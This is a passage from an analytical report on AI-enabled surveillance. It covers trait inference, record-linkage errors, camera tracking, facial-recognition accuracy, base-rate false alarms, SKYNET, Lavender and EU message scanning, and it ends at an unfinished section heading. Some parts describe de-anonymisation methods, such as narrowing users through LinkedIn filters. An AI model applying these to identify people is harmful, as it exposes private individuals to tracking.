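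A list of traits is weaker evidence than that score suggests, because an error in any trait can exclude the right person. Three such guesses would all be right only about 61 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes how an analyst might use such guesses. For the ten most identifiable Reddit users in their sample, the researchers entered the inferred traits into LinkedIn's search filters to narrow down who each user could be.

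Simpler programs can also infer traits. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used lightweight classifiers to find statistical signs of sensitive traits in Reddit comments, though how well the classifiers worked depended on the forum. Phone metadata can reveal traits without any text. The Stanford researchers used one volunteer's calls to a cardiologist, a pharmacy and the hotline for a heart monitor to infer that the volunteer probably had an irregular heartbeat.

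A writer's native language is harder for an untrained person to judge. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Salle (2023) reported that GPT-4, with no special training for the task, identified the first language of people writing in English with 91.7 per cent accuracy on TOEFL11, a standard set of learners' essays. But in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) found that models often rely on names, places and cultural stereotypes instead of grammar. Misleading hints easily changed the answer, even when the researchers told the model to ignore them. A writer who suspected this kind of analysis could therefore try to mislead it by mentioning a false home town.

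Nico Dekens, an executive at the intelligence software company ShadowDragon, said in MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) that LLMs do "what a competent investigator would do". An agency has few competent investigators, so the models mainly let it try to link records to many more people.

### Location and advertising data

Governments can also buy data that phone apps and websites collect for advertisers. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* lists the known purchases by the American military. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from apps including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and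 includes some people's browsing history. American agencies say they do not need a warrant for data they buy.

Such data may carry a device's identifier instead of a name, but the device's movements can reveal its owner. Suppose a phone in the invented country spends its nights in a building with 40 residents and its working days at a firm with 200 staff. If people's jobs were unrelated to their addresses, the chance that one of the other 39 residents also worked at the firm would be about 1 in 2,500. An agency with both the housing register and the firm's tax returns could then name the owner. The chance of a mistake is higher if the firm houses its workers.

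The building and the workplace identify someone only in combination, and neither is a secret. Lermen and colleagues cite two well-known measurements of this effect. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans, and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of people in a mobile phone dataset. *Ten simple rules for responsible big data research* compares combining such details to a chemical reaction that starts when someone adds the last ingredient.

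Anthropic's chief executive made the same argument during a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of the company's models. He warned that AI could assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. The measurements support his claim about what combined data can reveal, but they don't show that language models are necessary, since the phone example needs only a database query. Just Security notes that agencies were combining such sources well before language models, using software from companies such as Palantir that matched shared identifiers like names and phone numbers. Language models extend this to records without a shared identifier, such as reports, transcripts and posts.

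### When a profile absorbs the wrong records

Each added source creates more chances to attach a record to the wrong person. If a family shares one phone, a brother's calls and movements may enter his sister's file. Pavani and colleagues describe two food-court businesses that share a phone number. Software that treated the number as proof of identity would merge their records.

Sparse records can cause a system to merge two different people. Suppose a hotel booking lists only "M. Costa". It contradicts neither Maria Costa's tax record nor Manuel Costa's, so a matcher may link it to both. Many systems then treat any two records that match a third as matching each other, so they merge Maria and Manuel without comparing their records.

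On a benchmark of 5 million records, this chaining lowered a combined score for precision and recall from 0.667 to 0.002, because common values tied unrelated records together. On a small set of bibliographic records, where the matcher made few mistakes, chaining raised the score from 0.321 to 0.885 by joining records that belonged together. Pavani and colleagues kept the score at 0.667 on the large benchmark by comparing members of two groups directly before merging them. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* reports that better ways of grouping linked records cut errors by up to 66 per cent compared with simple chaining.

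Language models also accept new records more readily as a profile grows. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, gave models verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to it. When the new record came from a different company with a similar name, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted it 0.5 per cent of the time after seeing one verified record, and 24.5 per cent after seeing sixteen. The model also accepted far more true matches, so an overall accuracy score could hide the change.

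One wrong record made a model more likely to accept another. When the researchers replaced one of four verified records with a record from the wrong company, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, accepted another record from that company 55.1 per cent of the time, compared with 30.8 per cent when all four records were right.

The test used companies with deliberately confusable names. On Czech and Bulgarian records that included a full address, which was usually enough to identify the company, larger profiles did not make the models accept weaker matches, although a wrong merge still usually led to others. Nobody has published the same test on intelligence files. If larger profiles do make models accept weaker matches for people, the thickest files would attract the most wrong records, and those files are likely to belong to suspects. Han and colleagues found that requiring stronger evidence for each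 new record worked better than auditing profiles afterwards. They also recommend comparing new records with individual old ones, so that an analyst can check which record justified each link.

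## Making camera footage searchable

Cameras record people who carry no phone and write nothing. But footage arrives as images, without names or words that a query could match. Suppose the invented country has 500,000 street cameras that run all day. They record 12 million hours of footage daily, twelve times as many hours as the country's phone calls. Watching it all would take 375,000 people, each following four screens for an eight-hour shift.

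American military drones recorded more video than the available analysts could watch. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven with Google to speed up the analysis with object recognition. Hussain (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* that Google's employees protested and the company's contract ended in 2019, while the Pentagon continued the programme. The software company Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System, which now handles more than video. Investigators of an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 reported that the system included a large language model for searching and summarising intelligence reports. It is unclear how much anyone relied on that model.

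### From frames to tracks

Video search usually starts where Maven did, with a detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled pictures. For each frame, it outputs a list of rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score, such as "car, 0.93". Darkness, blur, obstacles and distance all lower the score. Distance matters because a person who fills only a few dozen pixels looks much like a bollard. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) notes that older detectors find only the narrow set of objects they were trained to find. He quotes an industry insider who said that such products were "sold and marketed way beyond real-life performance".

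A tracker then joins the rectangles that belong to the same person. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves about 6 centimetres between frames if the camera takes 25 a second, so her rectangles in consecutive frames almost coincide. The tracker turns the 500 frames of a 20-second walk into one track, a record of where she went and when. If the camera saves only one frame a second, she moves 1.4 metres between frames, and in a crowd the tracker may join her rectangle to someone else's.

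Trackers also lose people who pass behind a bus or another pedestrian. In a British test of a face-recognition system, one walk past the cameras sometimes produced several "appearances" because something briefly hid the walker or because two cameras recorded her. The testers could merge the duplicates because they had a log of each person's walks, which an agency filming strangers does not have.

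### From one camera to the next

To track someone from one camera to the next, software has to recognise her again, usually from too far away to use her face. It turns a cropped picture of her into a vector, much as an embedding model does with text, and compares it with the vectors of people who passed the other camera. It then ranks those people by similarity, which depends mostly on clothing, build and bags.

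The software can shorten the list by considering only people who passed the second camera in the few minutes when she could have arrived. Suppose there are 300 of them, and one stranger in 100 matches her earlier image as well as her own image under the new lighting does. Three strangers would then match as well as she does. If the software picks correctly 90 per cent of the time, it will follow her across five such gaps between cameras only 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of five). It will do worse among people in uniform, and it will probably lose her if she takes off her coat.

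Vehicles are much easier to follow because each has its own number plate. A plate reader records the characters on the plate with a time and place, which any database can sort. An analyst can then list every car that passed both a robbed bank and the farm where police found the money, with no machine learning beyond reading the plates. Dirt, glare, steep angles and similar-looking characters cause misreadings, and criminals copy other people's plates. A correct reading identifies the car but not the driver. American police forces use a network of plate readers made by Flock, and The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) describes opposition to it from across the political spectrum.

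### Matching faces with a list

Face recognition converts a face into a vector and compares it with the vectors of faces on a list. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and an operator sets the threshold above which the software reports a match. Police mainly use face recognition either to search an image from a crime scene against stored photographs, or to compare everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist while officers wait nearby. The second use, live facial recognition, is harder because the software has only seconds to find a usable picture of someone who isn't posing.

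Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested facial recognition on still photographs and live video for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. He used the software that London's Metropolitan Police had at the time, made by the Japanese company NEC. In searches of still photographs against 178,400 images, the right person came first every time. For the live test, about 400 volunteers and hired extras made about 4,000 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The software recognised them 79 per cent of the time at a threshold of 0.64, the strictest setting tested, and 94 per cent of the time at 0.56, the most lenient.

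At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 91 per cent of walkers when the flow was light and 85 per cent when more than 70 people a minute were approaching. On the most crowded day, it recognised only 77 per cent of people under 170 centimetres tall, probably because taller people hid them. After heat broke a camera in Cardiff, police replaced it with one that recorded faces smaller and at more of an angle. Accuracy dropped until the testers relaxed the settings that determine which faces are good enough to process. Relaxing them in London also helped, but some of the extra images were poor and more likely to match the wrong person. In separate tests with a phone camera, the lowest scores came from faces with reflections in their glasses or deep shadows around the eyes.

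Real conditions are often worse than in the test. The walkers' reference photographs were taken on the same day as the video, whereas a police photograph may be years old. The testers asked people not to look down at their phones, and the weather was bright on all five days. A mask would also hide much of what the software compares, though the testers did not measure that.

The test settings also show why an ordinary street camera is poorly suited to face recognition. In London, the software ignored any face with fewer than 60 pixels between the eyes. Human eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart, so a camera needs roughly 950 pixels for every metre of the scene's width. A 4K camera, whose picture is 3,840 pixels wide, can therefore cover a strip about four metres across. A view wide enough to cover a whole square would make faces too small for the software to use.

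### London's figures

The Metropolitan Police publishes a record of each deployment of its live facial recognition system. These are the totals from its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), for 6 January to 16 October.

| Measure | Total or setting |
|---|---|
| Deployments | 295 |
| Faces scanned (estimate) | about 4.65 million |
| Images on the watchlist | mostly 17,000 to 18,700 |
| Match threshold | 0.64 |
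| Alerts | 2,878 |
| False alerts | 17 |
| Arrests | 1,496 |

That is one false alert for about every 270,000 faces and one arrest for every 3,100. The police classed about fifty more alerts as true without confirming them. Even if all fifty were wrong, the rate would be about one false alert for every 70,000 faces.

The record cannot show how many wanted people the cameras missed. If the system recognises 79 per cent of listed people, as in Mansfield's test at the same threshold, the 2,861 true alerts imply about 760 misses. The real number is probably higher because the test conditions were so favourable. The police have chosen a setting that produces fewer false alerts but misses more people, which makes sense when every alert may lead an officer to stop somebody.

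South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that 87.5 per cent of the system's alerts in 2020 were false, compared with 0.56 per cent in 2025. It also describes a man whom police held for 30 minutes after he was wrongly flagged.

Eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police called the sample very small and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. But if a fifth of the people scanned were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance only about once in 13,000 such years. Black people would have to make up nearly half of everyone scanned for that chance to reach one in twenty, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The police may have used a different test, but Mansfield found the same pattern. At the most lenient threshold,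 22 of the 33 people the software matched with a stranger were Black, although Black people made only 29 per cent of the walks.

Essex Police paused its live facial recognition system after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO had complained that nobody had told it about bias in the software that forces use to search the Police National Database after a crime.

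Where police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist strongly affect how many wanted people a system finds. In Croydon, in south London, police fixed cameras to lampposts for six months and scanned 470,000 faces. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* attributes 173 arrests to the cameras, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate was about the same in both trials.

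### Why longer lists produce more false alerts

The software compares each passing face with every image on the list, so each added image creates another chance of a false match. If the chance of a false match with one image is *p* and the list has *N* images, the chance that an unlisted passer-by triggers a false alert is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. While that chance is small, it is close to *N* × *p*, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts.

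The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used this rule to estimate error rates for software from another company, Corsight, on the same video of people walking past police cameras. The laboratory measured false alerts with 180,000 images and scaled the results down to the smaller lists that police might use. Corsight's thresholds are on its own scale and aren't comparable with NEC's.

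| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts, 1,800 images | False alerts, 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 87% | fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The estimates are rough because false alerts were rare even with the longest list. At a threshold of 55 there were only seven, from three people.

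Suppose 10 million people in the invented country walk past one face-recognition camera each day. At a threshold of 55, a list of 1,800 images would produce about 175 false alerts a day, and a list of 18,000 would produce about 1,750. If the list held a photograph of each of the 20 million phone users, *N* × *p* would be about 0.19, which is too large for the shortcut. The full formula gives 17 per cent, so the software would match about one passer-by in six to a stranger.

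### Asking in plain language

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text together. It can search for objects that its developers did not choose in advance, so a user can type a request such as "a man in a red coat with a suitcase" instead of picking from a menu of labels. In Stanley's example, such a model might find a zebra without having been trained on a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes.

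The search works like semantic search of messages, except that the model gives similar vectors to a picture and a description of it. Software stores a vector for each person or vehicle it tracks, along with the camera and the time. A second model can then look at the clips that best match the search and answer questions about them. But a description rarely identifies one person. If one person in 500 has a red coat and a suitcase, 20,000 of the 10 million people who pass cameras in a day will fit that description, but only about two of the 1,000 people near one station in the half hour after a theft will. The search is therefore most useful to a detective who already knows roughly where and when to look.

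To save computing, models often examine only a sample of frames. If the software takes one frame every five seconds, a handover that lasts two seconds has a 60 per cent chance of falling between samples. Questions about behaviour are also harder to answer than questions about clothing. Stanley warns that people could ask for an alert "if someone is behaving suspiciously", but the picture alone cannot show whether such an alert is right.

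There is little independent evidence on accuracy. Stanley cites a test of one firm's new product by IPVM, a company that analyses the surveillance industry. Some results were "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad", but he gives no error rates. He also quotes researchers who found that most such models had difficulty with counting and with the positions of objects, and sometimes described things that were not there. Models have improved greatly since he wrote in March 2025, so those weaknesses are probably smaller now. But before relying on a search that finds nothing, a police force would need to know how often the software misses matches in footage from its own cameras. This matters in London, where the police commissioner, Mark Rowley, plans to make more use of AI to analyse CCTV. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force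 also intends to put fixed face-recognition cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

### Tehran's traffic cameras

On 28 February 2026 an air strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Two days later the *Financial Times* reported that Israel had used Tehran's traffic cameras to prepare the attack. Two people familiar with the matter said that Israel had hacked nearly all the cameras years earlier and sent encrypted footage to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel, according to the *Financial Times* account as relayed in The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026). A senior Israeli defence official also credited the hacked cameras with locating Khamenei, according to Michigan Public (2026).

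Both lines of evidence rest on unnamed people. *FT*, Bereziuk's summary for the Ukrainian news site Babel, describes the *Financial Times*'s sources as current and former Israeli intelligence officers. Israel benefits if Iranian officials believe that it watches them everywhere, so its officers have a reason to exaggerate. The hacking is plausible, and several outlets reported it, but most of them were repeating the *Financial Times*.

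Analysts reportedly started with the guards who protected senior officials around Pasteur Street, where Khamenei had his offices. One camera showed where the guards liked to park their own cars. From the footage, analysts worked out the guards' addresses, working hours and routes, and whom each usually protected. According to The Defense Post, they combined this with reports from the Mossad's human sources and used software to map relationships across billions of data points. On the day of Khamenei's meeting with senior officials, the cameras and penetrated mobile phone networks confirmed that it was going ahead, according to Lawfare.

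This is a visual version of tracing contacts from a known phone number. Analysts knew the leader, found his guards and used the guards' movements to predict his. Nothing described in the accounts required software to pick an unknown person out of a crowd. As with phone calls, the work grows with the number of targets. Following 200 guards for half an hour a day each would take 13 eight-hour shifts a day, and following all 20 million phone users in the invented country would take 1.25 million.

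Access to the whole network still mattered, because the analysts could not have known in advance which streets the guards lived on. If the footage went back years, they could also have traced the past movements of a guard they had only just identified. The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* notes that the same cameras are believed to be part of Iran's state surveillance system and to help the government identify and pursue protesters.

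London's system scans millions of people, but it too searches only for people on a police list. A state could try to name everyone by comparing each face with a register of all its citizens' photographs and taking the closest match, instead of every match above a threshold. Mansfield's still-photograph test worked this way and made no mistakes, but its register was less than a hundredth the size of the invented country's population. The state would also need a close view of each face, so it would have to place cameras at doorways, ticket barriers and other narrow points. It could follow cars with far less equipment, since number plates are larger than faces and each belongs to only one vehicle.

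## Picking out unknown suspects, and the problem of false alarms

A watchlist search finds only people the police already want. To find a plotter nobody suspects, software has to score the whole population, for instance by how closely each person's calls and movements resemble those of past plotters, and flag the people with the highest scores. Plotters are so rare that even a good program can flag mostly innocent people.

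### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 200 of the invented country's 20 million people are planning an attack. That is one person in 100,000, a proportion that statisticians call the base rate. A program with a recall of 90 per cent flags 180 of the 200. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent people it flags, is 0.1 per cent, so it also flags about 20,000 innocent people. Only 180 of the 20,180 people it flags, or 0.9 per cent, are plotters.

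The same calculation gives the precision of any such program:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of the population who are plotters and get flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share who are innocent and get flagged. The share for plotters is 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000009, and the share for innocent people is 0.001 × 0.99999, or almost exactly 0.001. Flagged innocent people therefore outnumber flagged plotters by about 111 to 1.

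The program wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, yet about 99 of every 100 people it flags are innocent. A salesman can truthfully call it 99.9 per cent accurate, but a police officer deciding whether to break down a door needs to know how likely it is that a flagged person is innocent.

| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Plotters flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
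| 0.1% | 20,000 | 180 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 180 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 200 | 180 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 20 | 180 | 90% |

Better recall raises precision very little by comparison. If the program in the first row found all 200 plotters, its precision would rise only to 1 per cent.

These figures are for a single run. If a program with a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent ran every day and flagged different innocent people each time, it would flag 73,000 in a year. If it flagged the same 200 each day, investigators could clear them once, though those 200 would live with permanent suspicion.

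The program is much more precise when it searches a group in which plotters are more common. Suppose investigators run the first program on 2,000 contacts of known suspects, and 20 of those contacts are plotters. It flags 18 plotters and about two innocent people, a precision of 90 per cent. The same program is more precise here because the base rate has risen from one in 100,000 to one in 100.

### The case against pattern-based detection

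After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies became interested in data mining, which means searching large databases for patterns that predict what people will do. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that this would not find terrorists because terrorism is too rare to supply a reliable pattern, whereas companies can predict shopping and fraud because both happen constantly. Jeff Jonas was the chief scientist of an IBM group that built record-matching software, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Schneier (2006), in *CATO Report on Data Mining and Terrorism*, approvingly quoted a passage warning that the effort would waste money, invade privacy and misdirect the time of security staff.

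The government had information about key members of the 2001 plot before the attacks, and the hijackers had many links to one another. Jonas and Harper concluded that, instead, agencies needed to get better at finding and combining information about specific suspects.

Harper (2007) told a Senate committee that false positives would expose Americans to investigation for lawful behaviour. The innocent people a program flags are by definition those whose behaviour best matches its profile of a terrorist, so the same kinds of people would repeatedly come under suspicion.

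The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), which warned of significant rates of false positives even in well-managed programmes, especially highly automated ones. The Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation had requested the study, and its committee included a former defence secretary, William Perry. The committee concluded that identifying terrorists automatically is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", as quoted in The Noisy Channel (2008), a blog about search technology. Committee members also said there were too few known terrorists and attacks to establish what suspicious behaviour looks like, according to a news story reposted by the blog CSIA Report (2008).

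These are two separate objections. A low base rate produces many false alarms even when a program has learned the right pattern, and with so few examples the program may never learn that pattern. Better software can weaken the first objection by lowering the false positive rate, but the second comes from a lack of data.

### Using flags as a first filter

Defenders of these tools replied that nobody has to arrest everyone a program flags. Abbott Analytics (2010), a blog on data mining, quoted an NSA data miner who admitted that the agency would probably be "wrong 99 percent of the time" but thought this far better than guessing at random. In the invented country's first row, the precision is also about 1 per cent. Picking from the flagged people would find a plotter once in 112 tries, compared with once in 100,000 for picking names at random. At the same Senate hearing as Harper, Taipale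 (2007) argued that counterterrorism needs predictive tools, and that features such as tamper-proof audit records would let existing oversight control them.

Whether a 1 per cent hit rate is useful depends on how the flagged people are then checked. If 200 investigators spent two working days on each of the 20,180 people, they would need nearly ten months, by which time the attack might have happened. The program therefore needs a second, quicker check.

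Suppose the first program looks only at phone metadata, and a second reads transcripts of the flagged people's calls. The second also has a recall of 90 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people. It keeps 162 of the 180 plotters and, if its mistakes are independent of the first program's, 200 of the 20,000 innocent people. Precision rises from 0.9 to 45 per cent. Listeners could then hear a month of calls for all 362 remaining people in about 220 shifts, compared with 12,000 shifts for all 20,180 people the first program flagged.

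The two checks together find 81 per cent of the plotters instead of 90, because each check misses some. The large gain in precision depends on the two programs making unrelated mistakes, but some innocent people might mislead both. An aid worker who drives to border towns and talks on the phone about cash and safe houses could look like a plotter in both her metadata and her transcripts. The table shows what happens if one in ten of the wrongly flagged people is like her, and if the second program just repeats the first one's results.

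| Second check | Plotters left | Innocent people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 20,000 | 0.9% |
| Unrelated mistakes | 162 | 200 | 45% |
| One wrongly flagged person in ten misleads both | 162 | 2,180 | 7% |
| Same mistakes | 180 | 20,000 | 0.9% |

A second check helps most when it uses different evidence. Two programs trained on the same past cases tend to make the same mistakes. A human reviewer adds little if she sees only the data that produced the flag, or if she knows the program's score and assumes it is justified.

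### SKYNET in Pakistan

*SKYNET* (2012), a set of NSA slides from Snowden's archive, describes an attempt to find unknown couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders by their behaviour. The search covered about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Software computed 80 measures for each phone, such as how much it travelled and how many calls it received a day, and looked for phones that behaved like a courier's instead of tracing contacts from known numbers.

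The analysts knew of seven phones used by couriers. To test the method, they trained the software on six of them and on 100,000 randomly chosen phones, then checked whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this seven times, holding back a different courier's phone each time. They treated the random phones as belonging to innocent people, which was reasonable because couriers are so rare that a random sample would contain hardly any.

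The analysts reported the false positive rate at a setting that found half of the couriers. A simple program that looked for phones close to the couriers' average wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the random phones. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees built from random parts of the data, reduced the rate to 0.18 per cent. The analysts then searched the agency's reports for the word "courier", took phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns from them, and added these to the training examples, which reduced the rate to 0.008 per cent.

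Across 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent produces about 99,000 false alarms, as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) pointed out, and a rate of 0.008 per cent produces 4,400. Nobody has published the number of couriers. If there were 500, the better program would flag 250 of them, and about 5 per cent of the phones it flagged would belong to couriers.

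Even these figures are uncertain. A rate of 0.008 per cent means that the software wrongly flagged eight of the 100,000 random phones. With so few errors to count, the true number of wrongly flagged phones across Pakistan could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 by chance alone. Recall is even less certain. If the software had found four of seven couriers, its true recall could be anything from 18 to 90 per cent.

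*The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Porup, 2016) reports a more basic criticism from Patrick Ball, the research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball said that there were too few known terrorists to train or test such a model, and that the NSA's assessment was "ridiculously optimistic" if it had tested the software on its own training records. The slides show that the analysts did hold back each courier in turn, which answers part of this criticism. But the seven couriers came from a group the NSA already knew, and their phones mostly resembled one another. The test showed that software could use six members of a group to find the seventh, but not that it could find a courier from a different network with different habits. Ball did not object to the method itself, and told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm.

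The slides also include a trial on all 55 million phones. The NSA was already targeting 21 of the 500 that scored highest, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The presenters took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It is some evidence, but it shows that the software's results matched the NSA's existing suspicions, and the agency may have suspected some of the 21 because of the same travel. The extra training examples also came from the NSA's own reports. The slides give no outcome for the other 479 phones.

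The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slides list him as an Al Jazeera employee and as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He told The Intercept that he belonged to neither. A reporter who interviews militants has to travel where couriers travel and may avoid long calls for the same reasons, so his metadata would look suspicious whether or not he belonged to either group.

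The slides describe an experiment with "preliminary" findings and mention no strikes. Porup's title nevertheless suggested that the program had caused many deaths, and he cited a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata". TechRaptor, which had repeated the claim that thousands of people would be wrongly identified, later called its own calculation a mistake. The 99,000 is the number of phones the software would flag at one setting, and the NSA's analysts seem to have examined the top few hundred.

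### Lavender in Gaza

The most serious published allegation about scoring a population concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that the army used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets (+972 Magazine, *'Lavender'*, 2024). According to their report, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

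The officers said that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the people it marked. That would be 3,700 of the 37,000, or a false positive rate of about 0.16 per cent if the system scored all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents. SKYNET's earlier rate was almost the same, at 0.18 per cent, yet nearly everyone it flagged would have been innocent because the base rate was much lower. Members of armed groups were perhaps 1.5 per cent of Gaza's population, while couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders were a few in every million Pakistanis.

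The 10 per cent figure is doubtful. According to +972 Magazine, it came from officers who checked a few hundred of the marked people by hand, so "right" meant that an Israeli officer, working from Israeli intelligence, agreed that the person belonged to one of the groups. The system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

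A careful second check could have caught many of these errors. But the army did not require officers to examine why the machine had chosen someone, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that a review could take as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. Officers said they used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would have removed women marked by mistake, but it could not show whether a man was a militant.

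The Israeli army disputes this account. It said that its computer systems only advise officers, who make the decisions, and it told CNN that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, according to GZERO Media. GZERO noted that the statement did not deny that Lavender existed. Outsiders cannot inspect the system or the list, so they cannot settle the disagreement. Whichever side is right, an army that reviewed every name properly would need many more officers than one that spent 20 seconds on each.

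### Scanning private messages in Europe

Some companies that offer messaging in the European Union voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse material and report what they find. Intelligence agencies don't publish error figures, but the law requires these companies to. The European Commission collected the companies' figures in its *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025).

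The companies mostly use hash matching. Software computes a digital fingerprint called a hash for each image and compares it with the hashes of images that experts have confirmed as illegal. Some companies use machine-learning classifiers to find new illegal images, or adults who approach children for sex.

| Company | What it counted as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, hash matching | Flagged items that a reviewer did not confirm | 1.14% | 0.54% |
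| Meta, all methods | Items or accounts restored after the user appealed | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Yubo, classifiers for new images and grooming | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |

All three figures are shares of the flagged items, so they measure precision, not the false positive rate. Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as abuse material. Even if all of those identifications had been wrong, the false positive rate would have been only about one in 370,000.

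Hash matching can be precise despite such a low base rate because it checks items against a list of known material. The Commission says that some tools make one false match in 50 billion comparisons. At that rate, scanning all of Microsoft's items would produce fewer than one false match. Yubo's classifiers assess material that nobody has seen before, and their error rate was more than twenty times Google's in 2024. Even so, moderators confirmed 87 per cent of what the classifiers flagged. Yubo is a social app for young people, where grooming is probably much more common than plotting is in a country's phone calls. The company did not say how many groomers its classifiers missed.

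Meta's figure includes only mistakes that users challenged successfully. In 2023 people appealed about 254,500 decisions and won 11,600. A decision counts as correct if the person affected did not know how to appeal or was too frightened to.

German police data suggest that the number of false alarms depends heavily on who decides what counts as an error. American law requires companies to send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house that forwards them to police abroad. German police received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, of which 106,353 concerned something criminal under German law, according to a joint statement by the interior ministry, federal police and commissioner for child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Many of the others, nearly half the total, may have been correct under American law or a company's own rules, but German officers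 still had to look through every report. The German figures also include services that the Commission's figures leave out.

The EU regulation that permitted the scanning expired on 3 April 2026 because the EU's institutions could not agree to extend it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. In July the EU adopted a replacement, which runs until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption in the EU Chat Control talks* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), companies may not scan audio or end-to-end encrypted messages, and software that scans text may look for patterns of abuse but must not be able to work out what the messages mean. A person must confirm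 any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it, because the law requires a second check for the methods that make the most mistakes but not for hash matches.

Negotiators were due to finish a permanent law on 8 December 2026, but on 2 December they still disagreed on its main points. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, the member states and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent, while the Parliament wants compulsory scanning aimed only at suspects. The Parliament's approach would raise the base rate, as searching the contacts of known suspects does, but it would miss abusers whom nobody suspects.

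### What language models change

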